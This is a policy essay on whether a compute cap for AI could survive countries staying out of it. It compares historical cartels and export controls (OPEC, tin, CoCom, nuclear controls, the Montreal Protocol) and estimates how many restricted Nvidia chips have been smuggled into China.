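Nobody can tell how long the rubber agreement would have lasted, because Japan's conquest of South-East Asia in 1942 cut off nearly all plantation rubber. The United States then built a synthetic rubber industry that supplied most of its needs by the end of the war. High prices in the 1920s had not led it to do so. A government that loses a strategic material altogether may create a new producer where no market price would have, although in this case chemists already knew how to make the substitute.

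### Oil: OPEC and its outsiders

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) produced about half of the world's crude oil in 1979. Prices had risen more than tenfold in a decade, which made it worthwhile to develop expensive fields in Alaska and the North Sea, and Mexico also increased production quickly. Between 1979 and 1985, OPEC's output fell from about 31 million barrels a day to about 16 million, while production outside it rose by about 6 million, replacing around 40% of the lost oil. Buyers did without the rest, as power stations switched to other fuels, cars became more efficient and a recession cut demand.

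That 40% is a crude measure of leakage. The Iranian revolution and the Iran-Iraq war removed part of OPEC's output without any agreement, and companies had discovered the main Alaskan and North Sea fields before the first big price rise in 1973. Even so, outsiders offset roughly half the effect of two restrictions on very different goods within a few years, and buyers' reduced consumption mattered about as much as rival production.

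OPEC agreed its first system of quotas in 1982. Many members exceeded theirs, so Saudi Arabia cut its own output to support the price, from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to little more than 2 million in the summer of 1985. The cuts helped sellers in Mexico and Britain, which were outside OPEC, as well as other OPEC members. In late 1985 Saudi Arabia gave up and began selling oil at prices that guaranteed refiners a profit, and within months it had roughly doubled its output. The world price dropped from nearly $30 a barrel to around $10.

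The low oil price shut many high-cost American wells and stopped the rapid growth of production outside OPEC, but it did not make the outside producers join. OPEC returned to quotas at the end of 1986 with a target of $18 a barrel, far below its earlier price. Saudi Arabia could punish its rivals because it had a lot of cheap spare capacity. A coalition limiting AI could not do the same, because flooding the market with chips would defeat the purpose of the limit.

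After American shale oil helped cause another price collapse, OPEC sought outside help, and in December 2016 eleven non-members, led by Russia, agreed to cut output alongside it. The enlarged group, OPEC+, still did not include the United States, where private companies produce oil without government quotas. The Straits Times' *OPEC+ set to keep oil output unchanged as Iran war, capacity rifts* (2026) reports that the United States continues to gain market share.

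OPEC has also begun to shrink. Angola left at the start of 2024, and the United Arab Emirates left on 1 May 2026 after years of complaining that its quota was too low. Iraq has warned that it may leave too. The Emirates pumped 12% of OPEC's oil in February, according to S&P Global's *UAE, OPEC's third largest producer, charts new course outside bloc* (2026). OPEC now has 11 members. The wider OPEC+ group has 21, according to The Business Times' *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026).

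These departures make it harder to distinguish outsiders from dissatisfied members. A quota based on past output penalises a country that has since invested in new capacity, and the more it invests, the more it gains by leaving. A compute cap that allotted each country a share of chips would face the same pressure from any member that expanded quickly. OPEC+ commissioned a review of members' capacity to settle the matter, but Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026) report in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* that Iraq held it up on 29 November 2026. Ministers postponed the decision on 2027 output until June. It is not yet clear how the Emirates' exit will affect the group's control over prices, because the Iran war has kept most of the core members well below their targets.

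### Tin: outsiders and borrowed money

The International Tin Council, a body of producing and consuming countries, tried to hold the price of tin above a floor. Its members limited their exports, and a manager bought surplus metal for a stockpile. In the early 1980s Brazil, which was not a member, more than tripled its output. China and Bolivia were also outside the last agreement, and the United States sold tin from its strategic reserve. The manager had to keep buying because of this outside supply and because aluminium was replacing tin-plated steel in drinks cans.

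The International Tin Council's buffer stock manager bought much of his tin with bank loans secured on the tin itself and with promises to pay later. On 24 October 1985 the money ran out. The London Metal Exchange suspended trading in tin, the Council owed roughly £900 million, and the price then fell by about half.

Production by non-members and weak demand made the floor price impossible to hold. The collapse was sudden and expensive because the council had borrowed to keep buying. If it had been limited to its members' contributions, it would have had to lower the floor or stop buying sooner, and its losses would have been smaller. A compute cap needs no stockpile, so the warning for it is the effect of production by non-members, not the borrowing.

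### How typical these cases are

The rubber, oil and tin agreements are famous partly because they went wrong, so they may exaggerate the danger. Levenstein and Suslow provide a broader check by comparing nine samples of cartels, two of them from their own earlier work. The samples came from court cases, legal export associations and historical records of international cartels, and their average cartel life ranged from under four years to ten. Levenstein and Suslow also examined 50 cartels in 19 industries, chosen because good case studies existed. Half of these cartels ended within about six years, but a few very long-lived ones, such as the diamond cartel, raised the average to 14. In a sample of 42 cartels from the 1990s, many collapsed within a year, and about twice as many lasted four to six years.

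The conclusion that entry by outsiders is a bigger threat than cheating depends heavily on the case studies. Entry ended just over a third of the 50 cartels in those studies, bargaining problems about a quarter, and secret cheating fewer than a tenth. The pattern is different in the larger samples of international cartels.

| Sample in Levenstein and Suslow | Ended by cheating or disagreement | Ended by entry or substitutes |
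|---|---|---|
| 23 cartels, 1819–1964 | 44% | 26% |
| 29 cartels, 1819–1964 | 59% | 41% |
| 54 cartels, 1888–1984 | 33% | 33% |
| 71 cartels, 1920–1939 | 24% | 16% |

These samples count cheating and open disagreement together, while the case studies count them separately. Added together, the two case-study totals would about equal the total for entry. Outsiders are therefore one of the main reasons cartels fail, but not clearly a bigger one than disputes among members.

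Disputes among members depend partly on how a cartel is designed. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a later study of 81 cartels that American or European authorities had convicted, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) found that cartels with a plan for compensating members whose sales fell short were significantly less likely to break up. About a third of the cartels had such a plan. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, though retaliation may be a sign that a cartel is already in trouble.

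None of this applies directly to agreements between governments. Levenstein and Suslow left state-run cartels such as OPEC out of their analysis because governments also pursue economic stability and political influence and can enforce rules in ways that firms cannot. Malaya's customs officers, for example, could charge a prohibitive duty on rubber above the quota, whereas a private cartel can only threaten its members. One of the samples they use still includes the rubber cartel of the 1920s.

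Agreements between governments also tend to last longer than private cartels, at least formally. OPEC dates from 1960 and the tin agreements ran from 1956 to 1985, while a typical private cartel lasts about five years. But Levenstein and Suslow warn that a cartel can exist for years with little effect on prices, and OPEC did not dissolve when its output fell by half. A treaty on compute could likewise keep all its signatories and its secretariat long after non-members had made it ineffective.

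## Which controls on strategic or harmful goods held without every country?

Rubber growers and oil exporters limited supply to raise prices. Governments have also restricted goods to keep them from a rival or to prevent harm, which is closer to what a limit on AI would do. Three of these efforts lasted for decades and began without every country taking part: the Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc, controls on nuclear technology, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

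| | Western embargo (CoCom), 1949–94 | Nuclear treaty and supply controls, since 1970 | Montreal Protocol, since 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stayed out | European neutrals; industrialising countries such as South Korea and Singapore | India, Israel and Pakistan; later North Korea | Most countries at first, none now |
| What outsiders could make | A growing range of electronics and machinery | Eventually, everything needed for a bomb | The banned chemicals, if they built plants |
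| What members did about it | Bargained for controls on re-exports | Withheld equipment and put pressure on buyers | Banned trade with outsiders, paid poorer countries to switch |
| Result | Heavy smuggling, but a continuing Soviet lag in computing | About 20 countries with centrifuges, nine with weapons | Production almost ended; one large violation found and reversed |

### CoCom and the neutral countries

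The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in January 1950. Its members were the United States, most of its European allies and Japan, and they kept common lists of nuclear items, arms and dual-use goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes CoCom as a gentlemen's agreement. No treaty bound the members, every embargo decision needed unanimous consent, and a staff of about a dozen ran the organisation on roughly $500,000 a year. The United States added pressure with a 1951 law that denied American aid to any country that let strategic goods reach the bloc.

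Countries outside CoCom mattered more as they industrialised. *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, a 1987 study by a panel of the US National Academies, reports that by the 1980s CoCom had reviewed about 20 non-members and sorted them by attitude. Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Ireland did not share CoCom's aims but applied some controls. South Korea shared the aims but lacked adequate controls, and Singapore, Malaysia and India applied few or none.

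The United States wanted these countries to stop re-exports of controlled goods, monitor the goods that the Soviet bloc was allowed to buy, control their own equivalent products and help with enforcement. In return it offered them the same licensing terms as CoCom members. None of the agreements it reached came close to covering all four requests. The European neutrals accepted controls on some goods that came from CoCom countries, but mostly did not control their own products. The panel concluded that CoCom could effectively control only goods that few friendly outsiders could make, and that it had to keep revising its lists as outsiders learned to make more.

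The panel called members' checks on exports to third countries the weakest link in the system, although it judged CoCom as a whole "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect". Only the United States tried to control its goods after their first foreign sale. Its allies saw this as an intrusion on their sovereignty, and the panel found that firms in CoCom countries often ignored the American rules.

Firms in member countries committed the best-known breach of CoCom's controls. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine sold eight computer-controlled machines for milling ship propellers to a Soviet trade body linked to the KGB, in two deals in 1981 and 1983 worth about $28 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied controllers and software. Both firms told their governments that the equipment was a simpler kind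 that the rules allowed. Accounts differ on whether the sale came to light because an employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom or because the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter.

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range so widely, from $1 billion to $100 billion, that they amount to guesswork. Even the lowest is about 35 times the price of the machines.

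American law has a test, called foreign availability, for export controls that outsiders have made pointless. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?*, the Export Administration Act of 1979 was the first law to require officials to consider foreign availability when they license exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets four criteria in its regulations. The target country must in fact be able to get the item, either by making it or from a third country. The item must also come from a non-American source, match the American product in quality, and exist in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective.

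BIS treats a control on a hostile country as ineffective when keeping it would not restrict the supply of goods that contribute significantly to that country's military strength. The test is therefore whether the target can get enough for its purpose, not what share of the withheld goods foreign sellers replace. For sales to countries that are not targets, BIS does not normally count goods as available if a cooperating ally sells them only under a similar licence, so an ally that matches the American rule helps to keep it in force. The test also gave exporters an argument against broad lists. The National Academies recorded the complaint that controls on some low-end technology were "virtually futile" because so many others sold it.

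Nobody has measured how far the embargo set the Soviet Union back. Wrubel cites estimates that the Soviet Union had illicitly obtained 30,000 pieces of equipment and 40,000 technical documents since the late 1970s, and that as many as 5,000 of its military research projects benefited. These figures supported a case for tighter controls, and they leave out whatever the embargo blocked.

Galeev and Sastry conclude in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that CoCom broadly worked, even though the Soviet Union became skilled at smuggling and copying computers. They add that Soviet agencies wasted much of what they obtained. A truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer, often outbidding one another. This waste complicates their conclusion, because a better-run country would have gained more from the same smuggled machines.

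### Nuclear controls and the centrifuge

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. Exporting countries also restrict sales of sensitive equipment. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every UN member to adopt export controls on technology for weapons of mass destruction, whatever treaties it had signed. Countries would find it hard to extend an AI agreement to non-members in the same way if a permanent member of the Council objected.

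North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later left, becoming the fourth nuclear-armed country outside it, alongside India, Israel and Pakistan. Sokolski (2021), who runs an American research centre on nonproliferation, writes that there were no such countries in 1970. That is doubtful, because his own introduction to *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), which he edited, describes how Presidents Johnson and Nixon overlooked intelligence that Israel had developed nuclear arms. One country outside the treaty can also prompt another to seek nuclear weapons. Within a week of India's nuclear test in May 1974, a CIA bulletin carried the headline "Indian Test Will Spur Pakistani Effort".

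The suppliers' position weakened as gas centrifuges spread. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium, raising the share of the isotope that reactors and some bombs use. In 1960 the United States persuaded Western research programmes to classify their centrifuge work, but it had already published most of the basic information. An American official warned that year that the method could let 20 to 30 foreign countries produce this isotope, according to a memorandum in the Wilson Center's archive.

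R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, tested whether controls had prevented that spread. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he concluded that basic centrifuges are now within reach of nearly all states, without foreign help or goods that export controls could stop. Of 20 countries that acquired centrifuges, according to his chapter in *Moving Beyond Pretense*, 17 began with simple machines that export controls do not effectively cover, and 14 reached a level suitable for weapons without foreign assistance. Other accounts of his research give slightly different totals.

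Kemp's 20 countries all succeeded, so the figure of 14 out of 20 shows how successful programmes got their technology, not the odds of success. It leaves out any countries that gave up or never started because the equipment was hard to buy. The finding still weakens the case for relying on denial alone, because most of the countries that got centrifuges did so by a route the controls could not block.

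The best-known exception is the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In 1975 he stole centrifuge designs and supplier information from a Dutch contractor, and he later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Kemp thinks the network's importance is exaggerated. The information it supplied was incomplete and often unreliable, and Pakistan might have progressed faster without the stolen designs. Khan's dealings also exposed his customers, because intelligence agencies were watching him. Countries that worked alone were much harder to detect. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it only 34 years later.

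Kemp does not want to abolish the controls. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he accepts that they limit the spread of better centrifuges and of other routes to the bomb. He also thinks they made things harder for Libya and Iraq, whose governments already struggled to build the research organisations that a weapons programme needs. In Pakistan's case, early detection allowed other governments to obstruct purchases and delay the programme, though not to reverse it. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, adds in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that states forced to develop the technology themselves have to spend time solving problems a supplier could have solved for them.

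The delay seems to have been useful because many governments changed their minds. The Carnegie Endowment lists six countries that abandoned weapons programmes they had begun or considered in the 1960s, and another 16 that have given up programmes or weapons on their territory since the late 1970s. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The official who warned in 1960 that 20 to 30 countries could make bomb material was roughly right, but most countries that gained the ability never used it for weapons.

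Kemp attributes this mainly to politics. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that states such as Italy and Sweden seem content with the ability to build a bomb, and that most governments value their economic and security ties with countries like the United States more than an arsenal. He therefore wants policy to concentrate on the threats and the desire for status that make governments seek weapons. But the effects of politics and supply controls are hard to separate, because a government that needs ten years to build a bomb, rather than three, gives its allies and its own successors more time to stop the programme.

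The number of countries that stop short of building nuclear weapons is less reassuring for a limit on AI. A centrifuge programme gives a country little military power until it makes bomb material, so a government can wait at that stage and still feel safer. A country that trains a more capable AI model can use it at once in its economy and its armed forces, which leaves it less reason to hold back.

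### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1987, about two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to cut production and use of CFCs. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

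Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. According to the text published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), members had to ban imports of the first group of controlled chemicals from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. They also had to list products containing the chemicals and stop importing those products from non-members, unless they objected to the list. Members must discourage exports to non-members of the technology for making or using the chemicals, and may not offer them new subsidies, credits or guarantees for plants that would produce the chemicals. The original version, also published by UNEP, was weaker because its export ban applied only to members that were developing countries with extra time to comply.

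Two details of Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol are useful for anyone designing an AI agreement. The trade bans need not apply to a non-member that reports its data and that a meeting of the parties finds in full compliance, so a government that cannot or will not sign can still avoid the penalty by following the rules. The treaty also defines non-members separately for each group of chemicals, so a country that accepted the limits on CFCs but refused later limits on other gases counts as a non-member for those gases. A compute cap that tightened over time could use the same rule to stop governments from keeping the benefits of membership while rejecting new limits.

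The parties also had to consider restricting goods that non-members had made with CFCs but that did not contain them, such as electronic parts cleaned with CFCs. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but a circuit board carries no trace of how it was cleaned. AI products raise a similar difficulty, because a customer cannot easily tell from a translation or a piece of software how much compute went into the model that produced it.

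The treaty threatened poorer countries with trade bans but also gave them extra time, and from the early 1990s a Multilateral Fund financed by richer members paid their added cost of switching to other chemicals. Because the bans, the money and the new substitutes all came within a few years, nobody can say how many governments joined because of the bans alone. Nordhaus later proposed a similar trade penalty for carbon, but his tariff would have to overcome much higher costs of joining.

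The longer deadlines also led to smuggling. Rich countries stopped making CFCs for most uses by 1996, while developing countries could continue until 2010 and some Russian plants kept running past their deadline. Many Americans and Europeans still had old refrigerators and car air conditioners that needed the gas, and smugglers supplied them. The parties responded in 1997 by requiring each country to license imports and exports. The smuggled gas came mainly from members, so universal membership would not have stopped this trade. An AI agreement that allowed some members larger training runs than others would create a similar incentive to supply the members under the tighter limit.

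A more serious violation began around 2013, when emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, rose although the treaty had banned its production worldwide. Scientists reported the global increase in 2018. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) then traced much of it to eastern China. Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan had recorded spikes in the gas whenever polluted air passed over them, and the spikes had grown. The researchers combined these measurements with weather data and computer models of how plumes travel, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

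Emissions of CFC-11 from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* puts that at 40% to 60% of the global increase, which implies a global rise of about 12,000 to 18,000 tonnes a year. Most of the Chinese increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Nature Asia gives new, unreported production and use as the probable cause. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, says in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* that its own investigation a year earlier had found widespread illegal use in the Chinese foam industry. Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants.

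Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) reports 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in 2019, compared with 7,200 ± 1,500 tonnes a year before 2013. By these figures, emissions had roughly doubled and then fallen back to their earlier level or below. The violation had lasted about five years before anyone reported it, and most of the reversal came within about a year of the first report. Some of the illegal gas is still trapped in foam and will leak out over decades, so the measured emissions understate how much the plants produced.

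The discovery depended partly on where the stations were, since the same plants would have been harder to find in a region with no station downwind. The Conversation (2019) notes shortcomings in the global network for detecting regional emissions. The other 40% to 60% of the global rise had no clear source at the time.

### Why the ozone treaty held best

The ozone treaty had an advantage over the other two controls because most CFC buyers only wanted cold food or foam, and chemical firms could soon sell them substitutes. The early substitutes also damaged the ozone layer or warmed the climate, so the parties later added them to the treaty. The Soviet armed forces had no comparable alternative to Western computers. Nuclear power was an intermediate case, because a country that only wanted electricity could buy enriched uranium instead of building its own centrifuges. But in 1973 the United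 States briefly stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium, and other governments concluded that they should not depend on it. Suppliers that restrict lawful buyers can therefore push them to become rival producers. An AI agreement that limited training could reduce this risk by guaranteeing members and cooperative outsiders access to existing models.

Members of the ozone treaty could also hurt outsiders while losing little trade themselves. A country that refused to join lost access to imported CFCs and to most export markets for products containing them. CoCom members, by contrast, had profitable business with neutral countries to lose, and could offer them only easier licences. A government that feared for its survival was unlikely to give up a nuclear bomb to keep its trade. Most countries have to import AI chips, as they did CFCs, but the temptation to stay out of an AI agreement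 would be much stronger.

Scientists could check compliance with the ozone treaty from outside a country, without its government's consent. Stations in neighbouring countries detected emissions of a few thousand tonnes of gas a year. Centrifuge plants, by contrast, stayed hidden for decades, and only an informant or quieter submarines revealed the Toshiba sale. Data centres fall between these extremes. A very large one draws a conspicuous amount of power, but nothing it emits shows how many operations a training run used or whether the run exceeded a legal limit.

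Supply was concentrated at first in all three cases, but for different lengths of time. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and after they switched to other products, newcomers had little reason to build plants. CoCom's members lost their hold on each type of electronics as other countries learned to make it. Kemp dates the end of the technical barrier to basic centrifuges to the 1970s and 1980s, only 10 to 30 years after the designs appeared, because manufacturing had improved everywhere and the old machines could still enrich uranium for a bomb. A limit set at a fixed amount of compute has the same weakness. TSMC and ASML may keep their lead for many years, but an outsider needs only enough older chips to exceed the limit.

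## How many restricted AI chips have reached China?

The most detailed public estimate is that smugglers had moved AI chips with the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI compute. The estimate is very uncertain, and courts have so far established only a tiny part of that total.

### Why chip leakage starts with the makers' own products

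The outsiders who weakened the rubber and oil agreements produced those goods themselves, but China cannot yet do the same with advanced AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Most of the loss instead starts when American-designed chips are diverted through third countries. The leakage formula leaves out this diversion.

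Diversion can grow much faster than rival production. A rubber planter outside the British scheme had to wait five or six years for new trees, while a smuggler needs only a buyer whose order the manufacturer will accept. Diversion cannot exceed the number of chips that manufacturers sell outside China. In the short run it adds nothing to the world's stock of chips, because every chip that goes to China is one that another customer does not get. But it still undermines a government's effort to keep chips from a particular country. Under a cap on training, diversion would move chips from places that inspectors can visit to places they cannot.

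High prices in China make the smuggling profitable. In 2024 one dealer sold about 2,000 H100s for $103 million, roughly twice the maker's price, and another sold 4,800 for $230 million when the maker's price was about $180 million. Chinese law does not forbid reselling chips that the United States controls, so dealers can advertise openly. The Financial Times reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion of banned chips between April and July 2025, when the United States also restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

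However, the same newspaper reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Chips were therefore probably not very scarce in China at the time, although weak demand or lawful purchases made before the controls could also explain the low rents.

### How Epoch AI reached 660,000

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute, or roughly what the AI company xAI had at the time. At the upper end, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres.

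Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, by counting chips diverted from the lawful supply chain and by counting chips resold to buyers in China. Each smuggled chip has to go through both steps, so the two counts should be about the same.

Epoch AI bases its estimate of diverted chips on indictments and press investigations covering 2024 and 2025. These describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equal to roughly 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowers this figure for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then raises it for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

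Epoch AI estimates resales by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. The Wall Street Journal and the New York Times found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, and Epoch AI allows for 38 to 150 that year. It estimates that a typical dealer sells about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Seventy-five dealers selling 1,600 chips each, near the middle of both ranges, would sell 120,000 chips a year, but a few very large dealers could make the total much higher. Epoch AI then adds about a fifth for chips that buyers obtain without a dealer. This gives a median of 700,000 and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

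Both calculations are Monte Carlo simulations, which draw a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculate the total, and repeat this many times to produce a range of results. Epoch AI averages the draws from the two, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities.

Averaging also narrows the range, but this is fully justified only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. Five cases appear in both sets of evidence, and the Financial Times's $1 billion may include servers that American prosecutors also describe, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

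Two companies account for about nine-tenths of the documented total of 282,000 H100e. The server maker Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 and the Singapore cloud firm Megaspeed for about 111,000. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips.

The share of smuggling that goes undetected matters even more. Epoch AI has no measurement of this for chips, so it relies on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It expects a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. The main text gives a detection rate of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, but a note gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%.

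In a simplified calculation, taking the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for Super Micro and Megaspeed, then cutting the whole total by a fifth for inaccurate reporting, leaves about 150,000 H100e. Dividing that by the detection rate gives the following totals.

| Share of smuggling that came to light | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

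This is close to Epoch AI's own diversion range. The two versions of the detection rate differ only at the low end of the total, so the inconsistency hardly affects the median. Epoch AI also says the true total is "almost certain" to be above 300,000, but its interval leaves about a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000.

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute rises from 159,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, while the estimated number of chips rises only from 169,000 to 280,000. Most of the growth in compute came from smugglers switching to Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell chips.

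The leakage rate depends on how many chips Chinese firms would have bought without the controls. Nobody knows that number, but assumptions about it give a rough range for the rate. Epoch AI's percentages imply a world stock of about 22 million H100e, of which China had about 2 million, including the smuggled chips. If China would have held 20% of the world's stock without the controls, smuggling undid about a fifth of their effect, or about an eighth if it would have held 30%.

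The total also matters less for a cap on training than for an export control, because dealers mostly sell in batches of a few hundred to a few thousand chips. All 660,000 H100e, pooled and running at full speed, could repeat Grok 4's training run in about nine days. One reported order of 2,400 H100s would need nearly seven years for the same run, but only about five days to reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. At the level of smuggling seen so far, a low cap would be much easier to break than a high one.

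### Do the other estimates confirm it?

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an earlier report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. On those figures, smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a median of 10%. The estimate also comes from a simulation, which extrapolates from known cases of small resellers and of cloud firms acting as fronts.

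CNAS researchers also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they do not have, and several sellers can list the same chips.

The analyst Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, then extended the CNAS figure to 2025. Epoch AI compares its results with the CNAS figure for 2024 and the ChinaTalk figure for 2025.

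| Median estimate | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI modelled its resale count on CNAS's, and all three rely on much of the same 2024 reporting. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also uses Epoch AI's method to convert chips into H100 equivalents (H100e). The remaining gap in H100e is largely because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were newer models.

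Customs records are a better check because they do not depend on journalists or dealers. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the Super Micro servers' price per H100e, that would be around 170,000 to 180,000 H100e through Malaysia alone. Trade figures from two countries often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods in transit, but this gap is very large.

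Individual transactions in public records are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

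These purchases and shipments total about $15 million, or 0.5 percent of the gap in the Malaysian trade figures. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so it says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The findings show smuggling through several countries but are little help in estimating its size.

### What prosecutors have proved

The largest criminal case concerns Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The US Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges in March 2026 against a co-founder of the company, the general manager of its Taiwan office and an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a Southeast Asian firm to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that many of these servers then went to China.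 They give the value of the servers that reached China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it was allegedly at least $510 million.

The prosecutors did not name the manufacturer, but Super Micro identified itself. It faces no charges, and it says the alleged conduct broke its own rules and that it is cooperating, according to WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). The alleged front company accounted for 5% of what Super Micro earned in those years, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). A manufacturer that sells so much to one customer has a commercial reason not to examine that customer closely, whether or not anyone in its management knew of the alleged smuggling.

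The broker pleaded guilty in the autumn of 2026 and must testify if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). He will be sentenced in September 2027. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and the Taiwan manager remains at large. The guilty plea supports the charge that a conspiracy existed, but it does not show how much of the $2.5 billion reached China.

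In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over forged documents for illegal server exports. The defendants reportedly include a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026). The prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers entered China. If so, a little over half of the servers reached China, which supports Epoch AI's decision not to count every diverted server as smuggled.

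In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports in Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation based in Texas. They exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Justice Department. They received more than $50 million from China, and the authorities seized over $50 million in hardware and cash, according to The Dallas Express. A court set Hsu's sentencing for February 2026. By December 2025 prosecutors had charged two other businessmen, one with conspiring to break export law and the other with conspiring to smuggle goods, according to Arnold & Porter (2025).

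The $160 million includes attempts that failed. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of these chips as having reached China, about 0.3% of its estimate of all smuggling. Other American cases are also small compared with that estimate. In Florida, prosecutors charged four people over a scheme that Epoch AI estimates involved 400 older chips. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three more people with seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips to send through Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

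### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, which began as a spin-off of a Chinese gaming company, is the most important case that has not reached court. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, containing at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia's checks found only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI uses the difference, about 50,000 chips, as the most Megaspeed could have diverted. Some or all of the missing chips may be in storage or at sites Nvidia had not checked. C4ADS found that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

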